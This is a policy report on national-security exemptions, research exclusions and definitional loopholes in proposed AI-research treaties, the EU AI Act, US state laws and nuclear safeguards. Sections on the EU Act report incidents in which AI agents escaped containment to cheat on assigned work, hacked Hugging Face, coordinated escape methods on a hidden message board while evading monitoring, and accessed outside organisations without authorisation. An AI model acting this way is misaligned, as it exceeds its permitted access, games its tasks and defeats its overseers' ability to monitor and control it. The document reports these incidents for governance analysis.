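# National-security exemptions and definitional loopholes in agreements restricting AI research

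## What would an agreement on AI research restrict, and what are the lawful ways around it?

An agreement restricting AI research is a treaty or looser arrangement among governments or companies that limits how far its members may develop more capable AI systems. Arms-control treaties are the usual model. No binding agreement of this kind existed in December 2026, although researchers had written a detailed draft and the heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slowdown. Drafters must decide which sites the agreement covers, what inspectors may see there, which purposes are exempt and how key terms are defined. A state or company that wants to continue restricted research can look for lawful ways to do so in each of these provisions. National-security exemptions are especially important because the governments that would sign an agreement also run military AI programmes and have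 secrets to protect.

### Automated AI research

Much of the pressure for an agreement comes from automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of AI research and development: they write code, design and run experiments, and interpret the results. People disagree about how much counts as "substantial".

Loosely defined, the automation of AI research has already begun. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code major AI companies use. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, said its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. But somebody still has to choose what to try and judge whether it worked, and the 80% figure doesn't measure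 that work. It is good evidence of heavy partial automation but weak evidence of how near full automation is.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the feared feedback loop, in which AI systems take over AI research and, within months or a few years, produce AI far beyond human ability. When it was written, some independent forecasters put the median date for automating the research process between 2028 and 2033. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), explains that this alarms people because, if models become more capable than the humans who design and train them, those humans lose the ability to impose their will. Even for someone who doubts that humans would lose control, the speed is a problem, because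 a loop that runs in months leaves little time to test a system before the next one replaces it.

Many of those who worry about this want the option of slowing down rather than a halt today. Anthropic proposed that developers build a mechanism to slow or temporarily pause work if systems start improving themselves faster than society can manage. It conceded that one company could pause more easily on its own, but that this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. An effective pause would need several well-funded laboratories to take part, rules for what triggers and lifts it, and someone to oversee it. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma and adds a financial reason not to slow down: Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares publicly at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the slowdown calls.

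According to Martin, many people in the industry believe that someone will eventually invent anything that can be invented. They tend to think an indefinite pause is impractical and prefer "pacing", which means slowing development enough for safeguards to catch up.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

In mid-September 2026, Amodei published an essay in favour of "pacing the frontier", and Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. An incident that summer had made agreement more likely. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned work, and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) called the leaders' statements "new commitments", which seems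 too strong, since agreeing in public does not bind anyone. Martin, writing a day later, found it unclear how either the industry or the US government would proceed.

Governments did less. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). On 13 September, ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that Trump did not want to cede the American edge to China. On the eve of the Washington summit, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

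The governments reached two small agreements at the summit, to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American passage refers to "SI", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese passage refers to "AI". Neither passage defines its term. This hardly matters for a dialogue, but in a ban it would leave unclear what was prohibited.

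A few days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing would keep talking to Washington but regarded the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies.

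The strongest claim about joint guardrails comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reported that the two presidents agreed to establish them when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article mentions no agreed guardrails. It is therefore safest to treat the joint guardrails as discussed but not agreed.

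Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did announce something narrower. He said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026) in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if fully honored, the understanding covers only how armed forces use AI and would not restrict military research on it.

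### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement with defined terms and fifteen articles. MIRI holds that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would most likely bring catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods, and the draft is correspondingly strict. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft is useful even to readers who share none of their fears, because its clauses are specific enough to show where exemptions would have to go.

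The first parties would be the United States and China, with other countries joining later. MIRI's *Summary* describes two bodies. The Executive Council, initially just the two founders, decides by unanimous consensus. It sets budgets and policy and approves challenge inspections, which one party requests of another at short notice. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks what they run, tests models and maintains the list of restricted research. It can also update most technical definitions unless the Council vetoes the change, and its Director-General can alter key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days without the Council's approval.

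The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs while it trains a model. It sets three lines:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run, get approval and accept monitoring.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training (further training of a model that already exists) is forbidden.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is forbidden.

These ceilings are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so nobody could lawfully train either model from scratch, though people could keep using existing models.

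A second limit, on hardware, would require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. MIRI puts the price of such a cluster at roughly $500,000 in 2025 and compares it to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

Sixteen H100s at peak speed perform 16 × 9.9 × 10^14, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations a second. Training runs fall well short of peak, so this estimate assumes half that speed. At that rate, the cluster needs about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. The hardware limit therefore helps considerably to enforce the outright ban at 10^24 FLOP, but does little to enforce the reporting rule at 10^22.

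Compute limits alone would not work for long, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so the draft also restricts research. Article VIII covers work that advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence or that would undermine verification, including work on more efficient AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many locations. Some of this research would be "controlled", meaning the Technical Body would monitor and review it, and some would be prohibited. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain unrestricted. MIRI's summary classifies research by what it would achieve, regardless of whether people or AI systems carry it out, even though automated AI research is one of the stated reasons for the proposed halt.

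### What a log can and cannot establish

Article VII of the draft requires monitored facilities to shut down if they cannot confirm that their chips are not doing prohibited training or research. One way to confirm this is with an attested log, a tamper-evident record of what the computers ran that an outside party can check. In a typical design, the hardware writes an entry for each job, noting for instance which program ran, on how many chips and for how long, and signs it with a cryptographic key. Each entry also contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so editing or deleting an entry later creates a detectable mismatch. An inspector can verify the signatures and compare the entries with what the operator declared, in principle without reading the code or the data.

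Logs only provide evidence about the machines that keep them. Suppose an agreement covers nine of a country's ten large data centres and exempts the tenth because it belongs to the army. Even flawless logs from the nine would reveal nothing about the tenth, and its missing log wouldn't be suspicious because the agreement doesn't require one. Chip tracking helps a little. Inspectors who know how many chips the country holds and how many are in logged buildings can subtract to find how many are elsewhere. This gives an upper limit on the army's computing power but doesn't show what the army does with it.

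### Four lawful routes

The army in this example has broken no rule, so its case differs from a secret violation. Intelligence work and whistleblower protection can help uncover a company that trains a forbidden model in an undeclared building. They don't help against a company that relies on an exemption, which could publish a full account of its work and still be within its rights. Changing the agreement's wording might help, as might giving an outside body the power to reject claims to an exemption.

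The most direct way around an agreement is a **scope exclusion**, a clause that puts a class of actors, sites or activities outside the agreement. If a treaty capped training at 10^24 FLOP but did not apply to activities carried out for national defence, a defence ministry could have AI agents design experiments and train a model at ten times the cap without reporting it to anyone. A private company with a defence contract might well be able to do the same, because the exclusion depends on the activity rather than on who carries it out. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes. MIRI's summary of the articles in its draft agreement includes no military exclusion, but governments that took up the draft would probably ask for one.

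Under an **access limit**, the site is still bound by the rules, but inspectors may see only part of it. For example, the ministry's data centre might have to respect the cap, while inspectors could visit its offices but not its computer halls. Training above the cap would still be a breach, but the lawful exclusion of inspectors from the halls would make it very hard to prove. Access limits are therefore closer to secret violation than the other routes are. Some limit is probably unavoidable, since no state will open a classified site without conditions. Even the MIRI draft provides for inspectors to review a developer's sensitive data in person at the secure training facility.

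A **permitted-purpose clause** allows an otherwise forbidden activity when it serves a stated purpose. Under the clause in the MIRI draft, the Technical Body may authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, among others. A looser treaty might simply exempt "safety research". A laboratory could then set AI agents to finding ways of making a model follow instructions more reliably. This is real safety research, but it also makes the model more useful, and perhaps better at AI research. The laboratory need not be acting in bad faith. Its own description of the work may be enough under the looser treaty, whereas the MIRI draft requires an outside body to approve the run.

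A **definitional loophole** is a gap between what an agreement means to forbid and what its defined terms cover. Suppose a treaty defines automated AI research as research that AI systems conduct without human involvement. A laboratory where agents devise and run thousands of experiments, while one employee approves each day's batch, would fall outside the definition. Even careful drafting leaves room for dispute. The MIRI draft restricts training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing they require, and experts could honestly disagree about whether a given method does either. Numerical thresholds avoid this dispute but go out of date. A training run just under 10^24 FLOP escapes the ban however capable the resulting model is, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect models of that size to be more capable, potentially much more, by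 the time any such agreement took effect.

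## What do today's AI laws and treaties already exempt?

No law in force caps AI research in the way the MIRI draft would. But governments have negotiated several texts that regulate AI, and each time they had to decide how to treat armies, intelligence agencies and laboratories. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024 as a kind of product-safety law. It places duties on companies that supply AI systems or general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) in the EU. The duties are heaviest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against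 theft.

### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. It also excludes any AI system supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page. The exclusion extends to systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. All these systems fall entirely outside the Act, so neither defence ministries nor private contractors have to register them or show anyone that their purpose is what they claim.

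A lot therefore depends on "exclusively". The legislators explained the word in recital 24, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU. Suppose a company builds a system that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs:

- If the company sells it only to armed forces, the Act does not apply.
- If it sells the system to armed forces and police, the product must comply with the Act, although the armed forces may still use it for defence outside the Act.
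- If it sells the system to civilians and an army later adopts it, modified or not, the army's use is outside the Act.
- If an army lends its own system to a civilian rescue service, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act and the rescue service must make sure it complies.

These rules are more careful than a blanket military exemption, but they would work poorly for restricting research. A contractor could run an AI research system for a defence ministry for years without having any obligations under the Act. If the contractor then used a training method discovered through that work in a commercial model, the Act would cover the model but not the research that led to it. Recital 24 addresses systems that move from military to civilian use, but it doesn't mention knowledge that moves the same way.

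The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's original proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes, and only where their use fell under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that the treaty provisions on that policy never define "military purposes". They refer only to things like decisions and operations with military or defence implications. By December 2022, the member states had added national security to the exclusion in their common position.

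The governments mainly argued that the EU's power to regulate national security was doubtful, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves it as the sole responsibility of each member state. For defence, recital 24 adds that public international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security, it cites the agencies' operational needs and the national rules that already bind them. Secrecy is presumably a large part of those needs, since an agency that had to document its systems for an outside regulator would reveal something about its methods.

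*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces the Act's exclusion to a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the court ruled that the national-security exception in EU law covers only purely governmental activity. Once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies. Member states responded by seeking an exclusion that expressly covered private actors, first in 2021 in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy and then, in almost the same words, in the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou thinks this exclusion arguably contradicts case law that ranks above the Act.

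The argument about powers seems strong for an intelligence agency's own work and weaker for its contractors. It is also specific to the EU, which has only the powers its members have given it. States negotiating an AI treaty can agree to bind their own armies, so a government that asked for a military exclusion would have to defend it on other grounds, such as secrecy.

Critics mostly worry that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover ordinary policing or border control. Member states have no common definition of national security, and the Court's definition overlaps heavily with that of public security, which the Act does cover. The Court distinguishes the two by treating a threat to national security as more serious and more specific than the general risk of disorder. But Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer can hardly apply that test in advance, when it puts a product on the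 market.

Vogiatzoglou nevertheless expects the exclusion to matter less in practice than its wording suggests. Security agencies depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier that wanted to benefit from the exclusion would have to build one version for the agencies and another that complies with the Act for everyone else. Data-protection law would often apply anyway. This argument is persuasive for products such as a tool that searches police and intelligence records, but less so for advanced AI research, where a large state might well pay for a separate system and the work need not involve Europeans' personal data.

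### Who decides under the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe, including the United States, also signed it. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions. The article also excludes national defence entirely, without conditions. The Council's founding statute already kept defence out of its remit.

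Vogiatzoglou finds the national-security clause especially hard to justify because the older European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. States that belong to the older convention remain bound by it when they use AI for security, which limits the harm from the clause in Europe. The United States isn't a party to the older convention, so it isn't bound by it.

The AI Act leaves a state less room than the Council of Europe's convention to decide for itself whether an exemption applies. Under the Act, a court can decide whether a system serves "exclusively" military purposes, the Commission or a national authority can contest the claim, and the Court of Justice has long read security exceptions narrowly. The convention uses the much looser test of "related to", has no court of its own, and leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. Neither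 exemption is strictly self-judging, since neither contains the "it considers necessary" formula that trade tribunals have had to interpret. In practice, though, a party to the convention that invoked national security would face little more than criticism from other parties, at least if it were outside the European human-rights system.

### Research before release

The AI Act has two easily confused exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts any AI system or model whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development, both when its developer builds it and when someone starts using it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model, whatever its purpose, before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. An AI system that analyses telescope data might qualify under Article 2(6) for as long as astronomers use it, while a chatbot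 would qualify under Article 2(8) only until its release.

Recital 25 justifies both exclusions by freedom of science and the wish not to hold back innovation. The exclusions also make good practical sense, because requiring a regulator to approve experiments before anyone knew whether they worked would slow down a great deal of harmless research, and most early prototypes never reach the public.

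How much Article 2(6) exempts depends on what "scientific" means, which the Act does not define. The most thorough reading is in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* by Pistillo (2025), who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. He notes that recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and he interprets this distinction using a similar one in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research includes scaling up or improving a production process.

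This suggests two tests for AI work, scale and purpose. Pistillo's examples of exempt work are interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal computations do, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular fault in order to study it. Examples of product development are better use of computer chips and training methods that repair weaknesses in current systems. On this reading, a company that built an AI system to design its next commercial model could not rely on Article 2(6).

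Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in the analogy. Scale is a doubtful guide because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. Purpose is hard to pin down because a general finding about how models learn may end up in a product. In a footnote, Pistillo mentions a rival analogy to the EU's data-protection regulation, which interprets scientific research broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. If the Court borrowed that definition, far more corporate AI research would count as scientific. The word "sole" would still exclude a system also used commercially, so the narrow reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

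People concerned about advanced AI worry more about Article 2(8), because it contains no test of scale, purpose or danger. Developing a model typically involves planning and small experiments, then a large initial training run, then further training to refine the result. Pistillo considers it unclear whether the exclusion covers all of these stages or only some. On the widest reading, a company could train the most capable model in the world and have no obligations under the Act until it put the model to use. That reading fits poorly with the Commission's account, in which a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, possibly long before release.

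The Council of Europe's convention also exempts research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activity has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the last sentence of Article 2(8), which keeps testing in real-world conditions within the Act's scope. The convention's wording is stricter for a dangerous laboratory experiment, because it applies based on what a test might do to people rather than where and how the test takes place.

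Academic researchers have the opposite complaint, that the exemptions are too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that scientists routinely publish code and models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and that this may make them liable under the Act. If so, the research exclusions give more protection to a company that keeps a powerful model private than to a university group that shares a weak one.

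Legislators amended the Act in a regulation dated 8 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the incident that tested Article 2(8). The changes, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the military and research exclusions in Article 2 as they were, but alter two other paragraphs of the article and add a new one.

### The dispute over escaped test agents

That incident was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reconstructs it from a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. Copies of the model had turned a piece of internal software into a shared message board, where they posted ways of breaking out. OpenAI wiped the board and closed the gaps, but a copy still running rebuilt it within two days. The company's monitoring missed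 all this, and staff discovered it roughly two months later because of an unrelated outage. In a separate case, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy think tank, argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, and the duty in Article 55(1)(c) to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. He regards the gap as structural, because developers by definition run their most demanding tests before release. The public knows about the incident only because two companies chose to disclose it. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

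Lawyers raised the same objection in October, after Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

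That argument has some support. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for them to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. If OpenAI later put the model on the European market, the Commission could reasonably ask what had happened in testing and how the company responded. But Pistillo limits this duty to models that the Act covers. If a company never releases a model or otherwise uses it in a way that counts under the Act, it is hard to see when the duty would begin.

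The Commission might instead rely on the sentence about real-world testing, on the grounds that Hugging Face is part of the real world. That argument seems weak. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape the company was trying to prevent. The companies seem to have the stronger argument on incident reporting. The outcome on risk assessment is less certain and may depend on whether they had already put the models to use.

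The Commission had reached no decision by 6 December 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies received", as Stanciuc reports. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but even a fine would not settle what Article 2(8) means, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

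### Models used only inside a company

Much automated AI research doesn't require releasing a model, since a company can use its best model to build the next one without ever selling access to it. Pistillo mentions that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

The EU AI Act doesn't expressly say whether it covers AI that a company uses internally but hasn't released. The answer depends on the distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. The Act applies to an AI system once a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It applies to a general-purpose model only once the company places the model on the market, and the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping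 before then. A company could therefore argue that a model it has never released isn't a general-purpose model under the Act.

Pistillo's reply relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. To write code and run experiments, a model needs access to computers, data and tools, and with those it becomes part of a system. So once employees in the EU start using a company's research agent, the Act would cover both the agent and the model inside it. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to weaker specialised models in internal use but not to the most capable general ones.

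However, recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines likewise count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential for such a product or service, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

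The exemption might shrink as AI does more of the research. A company could argue that an AI system that helps design next year's model isn't "essential" for providing a product, because customers can use this year's model without it. But if the company relied on AI for most of the work on its next model, it would struggle to argue that the AI was inessential to selling that model. Someone worried about automated AI research would want roughly this result, although there is no sign that the drafters planned it.

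The Act also has a geographic limit. Most leading developers are American, and even Pistillo's broad reading doesn't cover a system if neither it nor its output is in use in the EU. He describes the whole question as open.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law has no general exemption for research. It is mainly a transparency law, however, and each company writes its own safety framework, so the state learns about internal research but cannot approve or stop it.

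SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. States have little power to regulate federal agencies anyway. Companies may redact published documents to protect national security, among other reasons, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. The redaction rule is more like a limit on access than an exclusion from the law's scope, because companies must still manage the risk.

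The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 treated a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with an exception for training, developing and evaluating models. A company using one model to build another would probably have invoked the development exception. The bill also exempted accredited universities for their academic research. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

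US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems in interstate or foreign commerce unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Because the ban applies to deployment, a company that kept a model for its own research might have to answer the department's requests for information but would probably not need permission to continue its work.

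## How have states used national-security exemptions in nuclear agreements?

AI law is too recent to show how governments behave once they have an exemption, but nuclear agreements have a record of more than fifty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, mainly by accounting for it. States report how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where, and inspectors measure and seal it to confirm that none is missing. Several agreements let states keep military activity outside these checks, known as safeguards.

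### Paragraph 14 and submarine fuel

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. A submarine reactor is neither a weapon nor a peaceful activity. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) explains that the treaty therefore permits navies to use nuclear fuel of any enrichment. Enrichment is the proportion of the uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched below 5%, and bombs use about 90%.

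*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), the standard safeguards agreement known as INFCIRC/153, sets out in paragraph 14 what a state must do to use safeguarded material for non-peaceful purposes other than explosives. The state first informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that it has not promised elsewhere to use the material only peacefully, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while it is exempt from safeguards. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

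The last part of the clause restricts the IAEA, which must give its agreement "as promptly as possible". That agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and cannot involve approval of the military activity or classified knowledge of it.

Paragraph 14 is therefore closer to an access limit than to a scope exclusion. The ban on making weapons still binds the state, but inspectors lose their usual means of checking compliance.

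Mayhew traces the restrictions on the IAEA to the committee that negotiated the text. The agency's Director General had proposed that its Board of Governors, a group of member states, approve each arrangement. Committee members objected that the NPT did not forbid these uses, so arrangements should be quick and no government should be able to block one because it disliked the use. The committee dropped the approval requirement. That was reasonable if the only question was whether a state may have submarines, but it gives less assurance that the uranium is really in them.

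Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, stresses that safeguards lapse only while the material is in military use. But paragraph 14 doesn't define when that use begins. If it begins when the reactor goes into the submarine, inspectors can follow the uranium through enrichment and fuel production. If it begins at a naval fuel plant, considerably more material is outside safeguards.

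For decades nobody had to settle this question, but three programmes have since made it urgent. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but gave up the plan, and Mayhew found that no state had made a paragraph 14 arrangement by 2023.

### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its defence partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. The submarines would carry conventional weapons but use weapons-grade fuel. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2021), the fuel would be enriched to around 93% and would last each submarine's whole life, about thirty years. Australia would neither produce the fuel nor refuel the reactors.

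The exact quantities are secret, and outside estimates differ widely. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, estimates that the eight submarines need about four tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for some 160 warheads. That works out at 500 kg per submarine and 25 kg per warhead. *Project AUKUS* (Cianni, 2023) gives a figure of more than 200 kg per submarine. Even at this lower figure, one submarine holds enough for eight warheads, whereas the IAEA normally tries to detect the loss of enough material for one.

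Negotiations have gone slowly. In June 2026 the three partners told the Board that consultations on the arrangement were continuing, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). The consultations included how to define the area within which inspectors would account for the material, and how to treat the new facilities. Meanwhile, the IAEA has visited relevant locations in Australia and taken environmental samples under its existing powers.

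The partners have also accepted conditions that paragraph 14 does not impose. Their naval propulsion agreement, in force since January 2025, allows the transfer of nuclear material and equipment to Australia only after the arrangement is in place (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2025). They have also agreed that the finished arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action", but nobody has said whether that means a vote to approve it or only a discussion.

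China objects to the whole AUKUS plan. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that current safeguards cannot effectively cover the reactors and their fuel, so nothing guarantees that the uranium will stay out of weapons. In September 2026 the AUKUS partners called China's repeated use of the IAEA Board's agenda "politically motivated" and insisted that the drafters of the safeguards system had foreseen naval propulsion, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).

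The partners have the better legal argument, because paragraph 14 exists for this kind of use, but China's concern about verification is reasonable. Inspectors cannot open a working naval reactor to measure its fuel, and the clause bars them from classified knowledge of the activity. Seals and checks that a reactor is still in its submarine could probably give considerable assurance, especially since Australia has no plant for turning the fuel into bomb material. But the assurance would depend on what Australia agreed to beyond the minimum. So far the exemption has weakened confidence, although no one has breached an obligation.

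Brazil's case differs in fuel and law. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina and a joint inspection agency called ABACC, has its own version of paragraph 14. This provision, Article 13, calls for "special procedures" while the material is in naval use, whereas INFCIRC/153 provides that safeguards "will not be applied". Brazil proposed such procedures in May 2022. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes the facility visits, the IAEA counter-proposal designed to protect secrets, and the repeated meetings that followed. In September 2024 the negotiators tested a way to check the design of a land-based prototype reactor without exposing sensitive information.

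That is modest progress for more than two years of talks, but it shows that inspectors and a navy can work out practical rules. They also started while the prototype was still under construction. Inspectors can compare a building with its plans much more easily before the sensitive equipment arrives.

In May 2026 Brazil described the consultations as regular and transparent, and said its submarine "does not pose proliferation risk" because it would use low-enriched uranium (Delegation of Brazil, *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). It gave no quantity. The claim about proliferation risk seems too strong. Low-enriched fuel would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, but Brazil, unlike Australia, has its own enrichment plants. Brazil also treats the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors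 more information and wider access, as voluntary.

Brazil's talks with the IAEA may have slowed its submarine programme. According to the Wikipedia article *Brazilian submarine Álvaro Alberto*, a Brazilian admiral said in March 2026 that the launch would move to 2037 because of the budget, prototype tests and the IAEA negotiations. Because he listed the three causes together, it is impossible to know how much the negotiations contributed.

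South Korea came next, announcing its nuclear-powered submarine project in May 2026. It hopes to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s, with fuel enriched below 20% (The Korea Herald, *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, 2026). By September it had formally notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations on a safeguards arrangement (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). In November the agency issued its first report on the programme. South Korean officials said the agency "positively assessed" their cooperation and confirmed that they had met their reporting duties (Jung, *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*, 2026). The praise is for filing the right declarations at an early stage and is little evidence of whether safeguards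 on the fuel will work.

A critic writing for InDepthNews warned that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements would set precedents for later applicants, and named Japan and South Korea as candidates. The warning has held up well, since three states have now applied for an exemption that none used for half a century. Whatever Australia obtains will be hard to refuse to the others.

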